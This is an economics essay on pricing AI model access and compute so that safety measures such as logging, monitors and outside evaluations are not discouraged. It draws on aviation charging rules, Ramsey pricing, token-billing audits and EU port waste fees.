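# Pricing AI computing power and model access without discouraging safety measures

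## What AI companies charge for, and a rule from aviation

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) charge for computing time, for the text a model reads and writes, and for extras such as web searches and storage. Customers use some of these services for safety work, such as keeping logs of what a model did, running a second model to check the first, or testing a system for dangerous abilities before relying on it. They can lower their bills by doing less of this work. Airports also sell safety services, such as lighting and navigation aids, and international aviation has a written rule on how to charge for them.

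### The aviation rule

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes guidance for its member states on charges for airports and air traffic services. In paragraph 2.2(b) of the tenth edition of *ICAO's Policies on Charges for Airports and Air Navigation Services* (Doc 9082), ICAO (2024) advises airports to avoid charges that would put pilots and airlines off using safety services, including navigation aids and lighting. A matching paragraph on air navigation services, such as air traffic control, also covers new aids and techniques. In that paragraph, ICAO treats everything in its regional air navigation plans as necessary for safety and efficiency, which reduces disputes about what counts.

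Safety services do not have to be free under this rule. ICAO lets airports recover their full costs, including the cost of capital, but how they structure the charge matters. Suppose lighting costs an airport $200,000 a year, and 4,000 of the 10,000 aircraft that land there do so after dark. If the airport charged $50 for each landing with the lights on, a pilot arriving at dusk could save money by landing without them. Adding $20 to every landing charge would raise the same sum without creating that incentive. Daytime pilots would then pay for lights they never use, which ICAO generally objects to, but it makes an exception for facilities in the regional plans.

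A fee that an airline would hardly notice can matter to the owner of a two-seater. The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1794/2006* (2006), which set up a common charging scheme for air navigation in the EU, repeated ICAO's rule with light aircraft particularly in mind. The regulation exempted aircraft under two metric tons from charges for the en route part of a flight. It kept the cost of exempt flights out of other aircraft's rates and required member states to reimburse the air traffic services.

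Doc 9082 also contains four general principles, which ICAO encourages states to write into their own laws. Non-discrimination means uniform conditions for everyone who uses an equivalent service, so a foreign airline pays what a domestic one pays for a similar operation. Cost-relatedness means that charges reflect the cost of the service provided, and that no user pays costs that sound accounting would assign to someone else. Transparency means that users get enough information to see how a charge relates to a service. Consultation means that a provider explains its plan and properly considers users' views before it introduces or changes a charge.

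All of this concerns charges, which ICAO distinguishes from taxes. A charge recovers the cost of providing a facility or service, while a tax raises revenue that a government can largely spend elsewhere. For example, ICAO accepts charges that recover no more than the cost of security services at the airport, but it objects to billing aviation for general policing or intelligence work. The same distinction applies when a government makes AI developers pay for safety assessments. The fee is a charge if the money pays for the assessments and a tax if it goes into the general budget. The ordinary price of an AI model is less strictly defined than either. It has to cover the cost of running the model, but it may also contribute to training costs and profit, in whatever proportions the seller can manage.

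### How AI is sold

AI reaches its users through a chain of sellers. Chip makers such as Nvidia sell processors, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs). Cloud companies buy these in bulk and rent them out, often by the GPU-hour (one GPU for one hour). Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that capacity to train and run their models, and sell access to those models. Other businesses use the models to build products for end users, from coding assistants to customer support.

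Customers can buy the same model in several ways. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Amazon and Google sell Anthropic's Claude models through their clouds and invoice customers themselves, although Google also competes with Anthropic through its Gemini models. Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon's marketplace, where it converts usage into "Claude Consumption Units" priced at one cent each. The Amazon bill shows only a single line, so a customer who wants to know what a particular safety check cost has to look for the breakdown in Anthropic's console.

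Developers mostly bill by the token, a piece of text that averages about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. Input is the text that goes into the model, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Output is the text the model writes, usually including its reasoning before it answers, and it costs five times as much as input for every model in the table below. Cached input is text that the provider has already processed and stored, such as a long set of instructions sent with every request. Reusing it costs between a fortieth and a tenth of the normal input price, though Anthropic and OpenAI charge a premium of at least 25% for putting the text in the cache.

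These are standard prices in early December 2026, in US dollars per million tokens. They come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, except for the GPT-6 Luna prices, which come from a separate OpenAI price list.

| Model | Developer | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
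| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | $3.00 | $0.15 | $15.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (shorter prompts) | Anthropic | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna (shorter prompts) | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

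Such prices go out of date quickly. The previous version of Anthropic's model cost $10 and $50, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, so the new price is a fifth lower. OpenAI made the same cut when it replaced GPT-6 Astra in November. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* announced a price of $0.20 and $1.20 for the smallest model, Luna, from 30 July, and within three months Luna's successor cost half that or less. Google's price for Gemini 4 Carbon, however, doubled on 1 December, when its introductory price ended, as CafeF's *Điều Google làm khiến giá Gemini AI tăng gấp đôi* (2026) reported.

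Token prices are also a poor guide to the total bill. Willison (2026), in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*, argues that comparing prices per token no longer makes much sense, because models use such different numbers of tokens on the same problem. CafeF reports supporting figures from the testing company Vals AI. In late November, an average test cost $17.94 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $10.51 with Gemini 4 Carbon, which was still at its introductory price. Fable's tests cost only 1.7 times as much as Carbon's, although its tokens cost four times as much. Gemini 4 Neon cost less per test than Carbon, at $7.40, even though its tokens cost 50% more. Finding out what a safety measure will cost probably requires running it on a sample of real work and checking the bill.

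Still, the prices in the table differ enough to determine whether customers use some safety measures at all. Anthropic gives the example of a one-hour coding session with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, those tokens cost $1.00. Suppose the customer adds a monitor, a second model that reads all 65,000 tokens afterwards and writes a 500-token verdict. This costs less than one cent with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 54 cents with Fable 5.2. A customer who pays about 50% more for every task will start to question whether every task needs monitoring.

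Long records can also cost more per token. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, and GPT-6 Luna's input price doubles above 272,000. A customer can avoid the higher rate by splitting a log into pieces, but the monitor then processes less of it at once.

Prices also depend on timing. Anthropic takes 50% off for batch processing, where the customer can wait for the results, and charges double for its fast mode. OpenAI's fastest service for GPT-6.2 Astra costs three times the standard rate, rising to six times in March 2027. Reviewing yesterday's logs can wait, so it qualifies for the batch discount, but a safety filter that has to act before a reply reaches the user does not. There are also per-use charges, such as the $10 both companies charge for 1,000 web searches, and a 10% surcharge for processing data in a chosen region.

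Many individuals and teams pay a monthly subscription instead. OpenAI's plans include use up to a limit for each five-hour period and each week. Subscribers who pay OpenAI or Anthropic $100, $200 or $500 a month also get credits of the same value for the company's pay-per-token services, an offer that Willison dates to October 2026. An extra safety check costs subscribers no extra money until they near the limit, when it starts to use up allowance they may need for other work.

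### Where a price can get in the way of safety work

Testing a model or hosting it securely takes GPUs that the owner could otherwise rent to customers. Cloud companies, such as Google, also give discounts to customers who commit to spending a certain amount. These discounts suit a product with steady traffic better than a round of tests that needs a lot of capacity for two weeks and none afterwards.

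Providers also have to decide who pays for the work done on a request before a safety filter stops it. When Claude Fable 5.2's filters flag a query about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic often sends it to a less capable model. Charging the customer full price for an answer that never came makes providers with looser filters more attractive, while absorbing the cost gives the provider a reason to loosen its own filters.

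Storing logs costs money, and reading them costs more. By default, Anthropic requires customers of its Fable models to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. It is preparing an alternative in which automated monitoring runs on records in the customer's own systems, which would presumably shift the storage cost to the customer. A business that pays by the gigabyte for logs and by the token for a monitor can cut back on both with no visible loss of quality until something goes wrong.

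Outside evaluators, who test models independently of the developer, often have to buy access like anyone else. According to figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reproduced by Willison, running the firm's set of benchmarks once costs $2,407 with Gemini 4 Argon at its introductory price and $13,129 with Claude Fable 5.1. The second figure would be a significant expense for a small research group, and a serious search for dangerous behaviour may need many runs. Anthropic says academic and research discounts "may be available", but evaluators can't rely on that when budgeting.

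Where a law or contract requires an assessment, the fee for it can discourage safety measures. A flat fee burdens small developers most, much as air navigation charges did light aircraft. A fee for each additional test gives every developer a reason to run only the minimum number.

### How far the comparison holds

Doc 9082 is guidance. ICAO says on its website that these policies do not bind states in the way the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, does, though it sees a "strong moral obligation" to follow them. The treaty requires states to publish their charges and forbids them to charge foreign aircraft more than their own aircraft for similar international services. No such treaty covers AI prices. Competing firms set them, mostly without any regulator's involvement, and change them when they like.

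The larger difference is that AI companies face more competition. ICAO urges caution about raising charges partly because aircraft operators have a limited choice of airports and routes. A business that dislikes the price of GPT-6.2 Astra can try half a dozen other models. ICAO also wants economic oversight to reflect how much competition there is, and regulators to step in only when they must. By that standard, there is little case at present for general control of AI prices.

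The case for the safety rule, though, may be stronger in AI than in aviation. A pilot who lands without lights to save money risks their own life, whereas a business that cuts back on monitoring mostly puts other people at risk, and competition from cheaper rivals pushes it to cut further. Some buyers also have no choice of supplier. An evaluator who wants to know whether Claude Fable 5.2 is dangerous can't test a cheaper Gemini model instead, so for that purpose the developer is much like the only airport on an island.

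AI also lacks anything like ICAO's regional plans, which set out what is necessary for safety. Whoever writes a tariff therefore has to specify which logs, filters and tests qualify. If the definition is loose, companies will be tempted to call ordinary products safety measures to get the better terms.

Transparency is the easiest of the four principles to apply to AI, because it works without a price regulator. OpenAI charges $20 for input and $100 for output on GPT-6 Cyber, which it reserves for vetted cybersecurity users. That is twice the price of GPT-6 Astra, whereas Google sells a cybersecurity version of Gemini 4 Neon at the ordinary Neon price. OpenAI's costs may justify the higher price, but a security team cannot tell from the list prices that AI companies already publish. A company could explain its prices voluntarily, a large buyer could ask for an explanation in a contract, and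 a law could require one for safety services alone.

Cost-relatedness makes sense for a narrower set of items. A provider can decide to sell logs and safety filters at cost, and a law that makes an assessment compulsory can limit the fee to what the assessment costs. Holding a firm's whole price list to cost would be odd while its rivals are free to undercut it, and the list might change before an auditor had finished checking it. Non-discrimination also needs a narrower scope. It is realistic to require equal terms for evaluators doing comparable tests, and without them a developer could charge friendly evaluators less. Equal prices for all customers are not realistic, because sellers in competitive markets commonly negotiate volume discounts case by case, as Anthropic does.

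Consultation is the part of the aviation rule that fits AI companies worst. Google announced in a footnote to a 10 November post that the price of Gemini 4 Carbon would double three weeks later, and a firm in a price war is unlikely to ask its customers' opinion first. It could still consult the few who would know how a change affects safety work, such as evaluators and customers who run monitors on a large scale, before raising the price of anything they depend on. Even without consultation, a buyer can get some of the same protection by writing a notice period for those items into the contract.

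## Working out what each service costs

An AI provider that wants to base its prices on cost first has to know what each service costs. This is difficult because ordinary use, logging and testing all depend on the same trained model and often run on the same chips.

### From the accounts to a cost base

The first step is to list the services, which should be in more detail than on most price lists. Storing a log, reading it with a monitor and filtering a live reply use different resources, and a customer may want one without the others. ICAO asks airports to identify the facilities behind each charge as precisely as possible. It accepts broader groupings if the airport forms them logically and openly and guards against discrimination among users.

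Direct costs come next. These are costs that records tie to a single service, such as the GPU-hours a monitor uses, the disks that hold the logs and the wages of people who answer evaluators' questions. The provider should leave out anything it already charges for separately, so that an evaluator who rents a dedicated server doesn't pay for it again through the token price. ICAO does the same with premises that one airline leases for itself.

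The provider then works out each service's incremental cost, which is what it would stop spending if it dropped that service and kept the rest. This can differ from the direct cost. For example, dropping a service that uses disks on a three-year lease saves nothing on the disks until the lease ends. The provider may also record a security engineer's salary under general overheads even though it hired the engineer only because evaluators needed access to an unreleased model.

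The remaining costs are common costs, but some of them can be traced to particular services. A provider keeps spare chips so that replies stay fast at the busiest hour. Customers who need answers at that hour cause the expense, so a live safety filter should bear part of it, while a monitor that processes the previous day's logs overnight should bear little or none. When chips are scarce, the rent the provider gives up by using them itself is also a cost. The cost of safety staff should be examined in the same way. A team that tests a model before release works for every customer, so its cost is shared, but the cost of a team that vets outside evaluators belongs to evaluator access.

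Training is usually the hardest item to cost. The provider has spent the money by the time the model goes on sale, and can't recover any of it by dropping a service. The yearly figure also depends on how long the provider expects to sell the model. A $100 million training run costs $100 million a year if a successor arrives after twelve months, and $200 million a year if it arrives after six. A provider might be tempted to include the next model's training in today's charges as well. ICAO calls the equivalent at airports pre-funding, and accepts it only in specific circumstances and with strict safeguards, such as keeping the money separate for the named project.

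Under paragraph 2.1.2 of ICAO's Doc 9082, an airport's cost base includes maintenance, administration and depreciation as well as the cost of capital, and the airport may also earn a reasonable return. The general rule against charging for unused services applies here too. A state may let an airport include the direct costs of safety, security and economic oversight. By analogy, an AI provider could include a regulator's supervision fee in its cost base, provided it didn't also charge customers for the fee separately.

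ICAO wants the authority to assess all costs and distribute them on an objective basis before it considers what anyone can afford. The authority may then choose to recover less than its full cost in recognition of wider benefits. This order matters because a provider that started with what a bank would pay for logs could probably find a way to divide costs that led to that figure.

### Four meanings of cost

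People who argue about whether a price reflects cost often mean different things by cost. These meanings can differ widely, as in the case of a hypothetical provider that spends $100 million a year on training and sells three services.

- Ordinary use comes to 82 trillion tokens a year and costs $1 per million tokens to run, or $82 million.
- Logging covers 15 trillion tokens. The provider stores each exchange and has the model write a short summary of it. This costs $0.40 per million tokens, plus $6 million a year for the storage system and its engineers, or $12 million in all.
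- Evaluator access comes to 3 trillion tokens at $1 per million, plus $3 million for staff who vet and support the evaluators, or $6 million in all.

The total is $200 million, half of it training.

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, which for logging is $0.40 per million tokens. If logging is sold at that price, customers will buy it whenever it is worth more to them than it costs to supply. But pricing all three services at marginal cost would bring in only $91 million, and the provider would have to get the other $109 million it needs from another source or shut down.

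The incremental cost of logging is the $12 million, or $0.80 per million tokens, that the provider would avoid by not offering it. This is a good price floor because at any lower price, other customers would subsidise logging and the provider would save money by dropping it. But if every service were sold at incremental cost, revenue wouldn't cover the cost of training.

Stand-alone cost is what the provider would spend if it offered only logging. It would still need the model, so logging's stand-alone cost is $112 million, or $7.47 per million tokens. This is a ceiling on the price, because customers who pay more would be better off with a supplier that served only them. A provider that charged stand-alone cost for all three services would recover the cost of training three times. In practice the ceiling for logging is much lower, because a specialist could write the summaries with a cheap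 model that someone else had trained.

Fully allocated cost is the service's own cost plus a share of the common cost. Of the four measures, only this one recovers exactly $200 million when applied to every service, which is why accountants and regulators like it. Its weakness is the rule for dividing the common cost, which accountants call the allocation key. The table shows what logging would cost under several keys, under the other measures, and under Ramsey pricing, which is discussed next. The table assumes that volumes stay fixed, although real customers would log less at the higher prices.

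| Basis of the logging price | Training cost in the price | Price per million tokens logged |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost | None | $0.40 |
| Incremental cost | None | $0.80 |
| Fully allocated, in proportion to incremental cost | $12 million | $1.60 |
| Fully allocated, in proportion to tokens | $15 million | $1.80 |
| Ramsey pricing | $18 million | $2.00 |
| Fully allocated, in equal thirds | $33.3 million | $3.02 |
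| Stand-alone cost | $100 million | $7.47 |

An auditor could approve any of the three fully allocated prices, even though the highest is nearly twice the lowest. Each allocation key has its own bias. Allocating by token count overcharges logging, because storing a token takes less computing than generating one. If shared costs are split equally among the three services, dividing one service into two would cut each share from a third to a quarter, even though the provider's costs hadn't changed. Anyone judging a tariff should therefore ask which key the provider chose and whether it uses the same key when the result is less convenient.

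The provider could also leave training out of the logging price. Compared with the key based on incremental cost, this would move $12 million onto ordinary use, raising its price from $2.00 to about $2.15 per million tokens and halving the logging price to $0.80. This resembles spreading the cost of runway lights over every landing, but it burdens other users less, because customers who never log would pay somewhat more towards a model they use and nothing towards the logs.

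### Ramsey pricing and the customer who has to buy

Economists have a standard answer to the question of how to recover a common cost while discouraging as little use as possible. They name it after Frank Ramsey, who worked out the underlying rule for taxes in 1927. For each service, the price should satisfy

(p − c)/p = k/ε

Here p is the price and c is the marginal cost, so the left side is the mark-up as a share of the price. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. The number k is the same for every service and lies between 0 (marginal-cost prices) and 1 (the prices of an unrestrained monopolist). The provider sets k just high enough to cover its costs.

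The formula is based on the idea that a mark-up does harm when it drives away someone who would have paid the marginal cost. Few customers who hardly respond to price will leave, so the formula raises most of the money from them. Its simple form also assumes that the price of one service doesn't affect demand for another. That is doubtful here, since customers who use a model less also need less logging.

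In the example, suppose that ε is 0.8 for ordinary use and evaluator access but only 0.5 for logging, because the law obliges some customers to keep logs. A k of 0.4 then recovers the full $200 million. The mark-up is half the price for ordinary use and four fifths of it for logging. All three services happen to come out at $2.00 per million tokens. That is twice the marginal cost of ordinary use and five times the marginal cost of logging, so the single price is less even-handed than it looks.

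Suppose a new law extends the duty to more customers, and ε for logging drops to 0.45. The price of logging rises to $2.55, and the price of ordinary use falls to $1.90. Customers who buy logging pay a larger share of the training bill because the law has left them less choice. The same could happen to a developer that needs a particular test before it may release a product.

Ramsey pricing fits poorly with ICAO's order of work, which puts objective cost allocation before considering what users can bear, although ICAO allows charges to "reflect economic principles". The basic Ramsey formula is efficient on its own terms, but it counts only what buyers and sellers gain, so it leaves out the benefit of a log or a test to others. For safety measures that people can't avoid buying, I think incremental cost plus a modest, published contribution to common costs is a safer starting point than the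 Ramsey price.

### What economists have found about AI prices

In *The Economics of Large Language Models*, Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025) modelled a single seller whose buyers use a model for many tasks and privately know what each task is worth to them. Using more tokens makes each task's result more precise, with diminishing returns. They showed that, for a common type of production function, one number summarizes a buyer's whole list of tasks. Suppose, for example, that doubling both the input and the output tokens on a task raises its precision by about 41%. A buyer with many tasks of modest value then has the same number as a buyer with a quarter as many tasks, each worth twice as much. Both buyers use the same total number of tokens, so the seller can offer a menu of token budgets without knowing what buyers use them for.

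The later version, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025, revised 2026), describes the most profitable contract, in which buyers commit to a budget and spend it on different kinds of tokens priced at marginal cost. The seller therefore earns its profit on the commitment. The Toulouse School of Economics' explainer on this work, *How should AI be priced?* (2026), adds that marginal cost is also the efficient token price.

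Even with efficient prices, buyers might do little monitoring. In the 2025 model, with the same returns as above, the number of tokens a buyer uses on a task rises with the square of the task's value to that buyer. A monitoring task worth half as much to the buyer as a coding task therefore gets a quarter of the tokens, regardless of its value to other people.

The explainer also argues that developers' flat price per token, without subscription fees or bundles, suggests that they put growth ahead of short-term profit. The evidence for this is weak, because a flat price can be far above marginal cost and large customers negotiate discounts that aren't included in list prices.

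Market data give a better idea of the gap. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, collected prices and usage from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models, and checked many of their findings against customer records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. Prices were about 4% higher for each extra point a model scored on an index of benchmark results. At the same score, open models, whose trained weights anyone can download and run, cost 87% less than closed ones.

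A closed model cost seven or eight times as much as an open model with the same score. The difference isn't all profit, because a company that hosts someone else's open model has no training costs to recover, and customers may value qualities that benchmarks miss. The gap was still there in July 2026, when an OpenRouter analyst quoted in Quartz (2026) put the prices of open Chinese models 60% to 90% below those of their leading American counterparts.

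Competition among hosts seems to keep open-model prices fairly close to the cost of computing. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimated the cost of serving two of Meta's Llama 3 models on GPUs rented at $2 an hour, and found that hosts appeared to charge less than twice that. But Demirer and colleagues found large price differences between hosts of the same open model, and speed explained only part of them.

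Different sellers of the same closed model charged almost identical prices. Weighted by usage, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open ones. List prices in December 2026 also seem to be based more on rivals' prices than on costs. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same input and output prices. Three companies with different models and chips all charge five times as much for output as for input, and it is very unlikely that their costs all have that same ratio.

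A list price is poor evidence of what a closed model costs to run. A regulator or large buyer who needs that figure has to see the provider's accounts. Without them, they can roughly check marginal cost against what several competing hosts charge for an open model of similar size, if the developer will disclose the closed model's size.

Demirer and colleagues also estimated the elasticity that Ramsey pricing requires. They used daily changes in what hosts charged for the same open model, so that differences in quality between models would not affect the estimate. A 1% higher price was associated with about 1.1% fewer tokens. Some of that response came from OpenRouter's software, which automatically sends requests to cheaper hosts.

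As this estimate shows, putting a measured elasticity straight into the formula would be risky. With ε at 1.1 and k at 1, a profit-seeking host would charge about ten times its marginal cost, a far larger mark-up than those on the Llama models. Customers probably respond to prices much more strongly over months than over days. The estimate also covers ordinary traffic, and demand for logging or evaluator access could be quite different.

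### Checking the meter

Customers who can't count the tokens they are charged for can be billed unfairly even when the price per token is fair. Many providers charge for the reasoning a model writes before it answers but show only the answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic, for example, told users of its Claude 4 models that they would pay for the full reasoning rather than the shorter summary they saw. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) includes a sample request with 2,624 tokens of hidden reasoning, which would cost about ten cents at GPT-6.2 Astra's output price.

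Hidden reasoning matters for safety work because a monitor's visible output is often very short. If the Fable 5.2 monitor that costs 54 cents per coding session first generates 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, the cost rises to 94 cents, and the customer has to trust the provider about the extra 40 cents.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes two ways a provider could inflate a bill based on token counts: reporting tokens that the model never produced, or making the model reason for longer than the task needs. Metering would not detect the second method, because the token count would be accurate.

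A provider also chooses the default amount of reasoning, so it can end up with long reasoning without bad intentions. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a provider that sets both a token price and a default, and a user who can accept the default, change it or leave. In the model, the default affected how much reasoning users bought only if they valued the convenience of not changing it. Customers who run a monitor thousands of times a day have good reason to set the amount themselves.

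A provider can over-report tokens even when the customer can read every word, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens. The provider could report four shorter tokens and double the charge. They proved that, if every character has the same price, charging by the character is the only pricing rule that removes the incentive to over-report. "Damascus" has eight letters however the provider splits it. The provider's margin would then vary from token to token, but it could keep the same average margin. Charging by the character doesn't help with hidden reasoning, because the customer can't count those characters either.

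Researchers have also designed audits to detect inflated token counts. In *CoIn* (2025), the provider commits to a digital fingerprint of the hidden reasoning, and an independent auditor checks the token count and whether sampled passages are relevant to the answer. This method detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts. PALACE, the method in *Predictive Auditing*, uses the question and answer to estimate how long the reasoning should have been, and flags bills that differ widely from the estimate.

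*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) proposes a statistical test for over-reported token counts in text the customer can see. An auditor sends a series of requests and compares each reported count with the average number of tokens the model would use for that text. The test works like a series of bets that the provider is over-reporting, starting with a stake of $1. If the provider is honest, the bets are fair, so the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor flags the provider if the stake passes $20. In experiments with open models, the test caught the dishonest reporting policies within about 70 replies. The auditor needs the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, so the developer of a closed model would have to agree to share them or be required to.

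These results look weaker against a provider that knows how the audit works. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a provider could inflate bills without detection. Undetected inflation averaged 1,469% against CoIn and 247% against PALACE, and totalled 50.85% against the statistical test. At the highest rate, an honest $100 charge for reasoning becomes $1,569. All three audits relied on material from the provider, such as its reasoning text, its training data for the auditor or its own counts. The paper offers no evidence that any real company overcharges.

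Better audit design helps somewhat. When the auditor chose its scoring model only after the provider had committed to its reasoning, the share of fabricated passages that passed CoIn's check fell from 73% to at most 28%. Hoque and colleagues consider sealed hardware that counts tokens and signs a receipt a stronger remedy. That would be enough to verify the count for visible text. For hidden reasoning, the hardware or a cryptographic proof would also have to show that the model produced the tokens, or a third party would have to run the request again. The researchers discuss these remedies but don't build them, and their cost at scale is unknown.

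Until such checks exist, a provider can bill safety services by units both sides can count, such as records reviewed or tests completed. A customer could check the invoice against its own files. But the provider would profit from having the monitor reason less about each record, so the contract would need a quality check, such as a few planted records that a competent monitor should flag.

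## Finding out whether a price discourages a safety measure

A price that exactly matches the provider's costs can still lead customers to skip a worthwhile safety measure. Customers compare the price with their own benefit from the measure, and much of the benefit may go to other people.

### Why a cost-reflective price can be too high

Let b be the benefit of a measure to the customer who buys it, e the external benefit (the part that goes to other people), c the cost of supplying it and p its price. The customer buys when b is at least p. Society as a whole gains when b + e is at least c. The two conditions coincide when

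p = c − e

because b ≥ c − e means the same as b + e ≥ c.

Suppose it costs $2 to have a second model check a task. The check is worth $1 to the customer, who occasionally avoids an embarrassing mistake, and $5 to the people whose money or data a bad result would put at risk. The customer skips the check if it is priced at its $2 cost, because it is worth only $1 to them. Skipping it saves $2 but gives up $6 of benefit in total.

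The formula gives a price of −$3, so the provider would pay customers to run the check. This customer would run it at any price up to $1. The payment matters only for customers who find the check a nuisance, for instance because it slows their product. A customer who loses $2 from the delay should still run the check, since the $5 gain to other people exceeds that loss plus the check's $2 cost. In practice, a price of zero is usually low enough, and it avoids paying customers to run checks whose results they ignore.

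Customers are sometimes right to skip a measure. If the check were worth only 50 cents to other people, its total benefit would be $1.50, less than it costs. Anyone who wants a lower price therefore has to show that the external benefit is large, and that benefit is often the hardest of these numbers to find.

The law can also change whether a discount is needed. If it required the customer to compensate other people for $2 of the $5, b would rise to $3 and e would fall to $3. The customer would then buy the check at full cost, so a discount would achieve nothing.

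A provider that charges c − e loses e on every unit it sells. ICAO accepts shortfalls of this kind, but airport authorities often have government backing. An AI company has to recover the loss from its other customers.

### Adding external benefits to the Ramsey rule

With external benefits included, the basic Ramsey formula becomes

(p − c + e/(1+λ))/p = λ/((1+λ)ε)

Here c is marginal cost, ε is again the elasticity of demand, and λ (lambda) measures the value of a dollar towards cost recovery. Suppose a grant covers one dollar of the provider's common costs, so the provider needs one dollar less from its customers. Customers and outsiders then gain 1 + λ dollars, which is the dollar itself plus λ from purchases that the higher prices had prevented.

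The k in the earlier formula equals λ/(1+λ), so a k of 0.4 corresponds to a λ of about 0.67. When e is zero, the new formula reduces to the old one. When λ is zero, meaning that raising the money does no harm, the new formula reduces to p = c − e. The external benefit is divided by 1 + λ because it doesn't help pay for training, while a price cut loses revenue that the provider has to replace. At a λ of 0.67, a $5 benefit to other people counts as about $3.

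In the example of the provider with $200 million in costs, Ramsey pricing put ordinary use, logging and evaluator access all at $2.00 per million tokens. Suppose each million tokens logged brings other people a benefit of 30 cents, and the other two services bring them none. If volumes again stay fixed, the price of logging falls to about $1.41 and the other two prices rise to about $2.10. Logging still contributes about $9 million to training, half as much as before. Its price falls by more than 30 cents because the mark-up is a percentage, so a lower starting point also shrinks the mark-up.

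At an external benefit of about 74 cents, the price of logging reaches zero and the other customers pay $2.35. The formula doesn't work beyond that point, because a percentage change from a price of zero is undefined. Hardly anyone will know a log's benefit to other people accurately enough to tell 30 cents from 74, so the formula is more useful for deciding which way to adjust a price than for setting the exact amount. It supports a lower price for services that protect outsiders, and a smaller discount when the provider has trouble covering its common costs.

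### A test in five steps

Anyone judging a tariff can work through these questions for each safety measure.

1. Does the measure have its own price? This may be a line on the bill, a more expensive subscription (as when Microsoft charged extra for detailed security logs) or simply the additional tokens that a check uses. If customers pay the same with or without the measure, its price can't be what puts them off.

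2. Can the customer decline it? Cutting back counts as declining. A customer may monitor one task in ten, delete logs after a week or switch to a weaker monitor. Where a law or contract requires the measure, a high price is more likely to lower its quality than to stop people buying it.

3. Who benefits? It helps to list what the customer gains and what other people gain, in money where possible, and to count any harm the customer would have to compensate as the customer's own. If nearly all the benefit goes to the customer, a price that reflects cost is probably fine.

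4. How does take-up change with the price? Past price changes give some indication, but a provider often changes the product at the same time. A trial that offers randomly chosen customers a different price gives better evidence. It should count how much customers use the measure, since some will sign up for a free monitor and never read its alerts.

5. Is price the real obstacle? A filter may delay every reply by a second. A hospital may refuse to let a provider keep its logs on any terms, because they contain patients' details. Free access doesn't help an evaluator whom the developer won't approve. Interviews can reveal such reasons, but customers who hope for a discount will tend to blame the price, so it is worth checking whether they take the measure when it is free.

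A trial can also show whether a discount is worth its cost. Suppose a provider sells monitoring at cost, for $2 a month, and the benefit to other people is again $5 per customer. It charges 1,000 randomly chosen customers the usual price and offers another 1,000 a free month. In the first group 200 use the monitor, and in the second 240 do. Price is evidently not the main obstacle for the 760 who don't use it even when it is free.

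The free month costs the provider $480. The 200 customers who would have paid anyway save $400. The 40 new users gain perhaps $1 each, and other people gain $200 from their monitoring. These benefits total $640, so the offer is worthwhile if λ is below about a third. At a λ of 0.67, the harm from replacing the lost revenue would exceed the benefit of the extra monitoring. If 500 customers had used the free monitor, the benefits would have been $2,200 against a cost of $1,000, and the offer would have been worthwhile even at that λ.

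The size and length of the trial matter too. With 1,000 customers in each group, a difference of 40 is only just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 in each group, chance could easily explain the same percentage difference. A single free month may understate the response, because few companies will rebuild their systems around a monitor they expect to pay for the next month.

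### What happened when ports stopped charging for garbage

Ships present a similar problem. A ship may have to pay to bring its waste ashore, while dumping it at sea is free unless someone notices. The dumping mainly harms other people.

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/883* (2019), ships pay ports a waste fee whether or not they deliver any waste. This "indirect fee" must cover the administrative costs and at least 30% of the direct costs of handling waste, or more if garbage alone accounts for more than 30%. Ships can deliver garbage without paying more, up to the storage capacity they have declared. Ports may still charge by quantity for the remaining cost of other waste, such as oil and sewage. Ships must also deliver their waste before leaving port, unless they have room to store it until the next one.

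The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), written to support the proposal, estimates the external benefit. If ships delivered another 5,800 to 8,200 tonnes of garbage a year, beach cleaning would cost €1.6 million to €2.3 million less and the fishing industry would avoid €1.2 million to €1.6 million in damage. The benefit is roughly €480 a tonne, without counting harm to wildlife. By the formula p = c − e, a port that can handle an extra tonne for less than €480 should charge nothing for it. The estimate assumes that garbage which doesn't reach a port ends up in the sea, and that the damage rises in proportion to the quantity.

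It is much less clear how much the fee changes what ships do. An earlier directive, from 2000, required most ships to help pay for waste facilities whether or not they used them, but ports interpreted this differently. Some charged a flat fee for everything, others refunded part of the fee to ships that delivered waste, and a few still charged only by the quantity delivered. Comparing these ports could have shown which system worked best.

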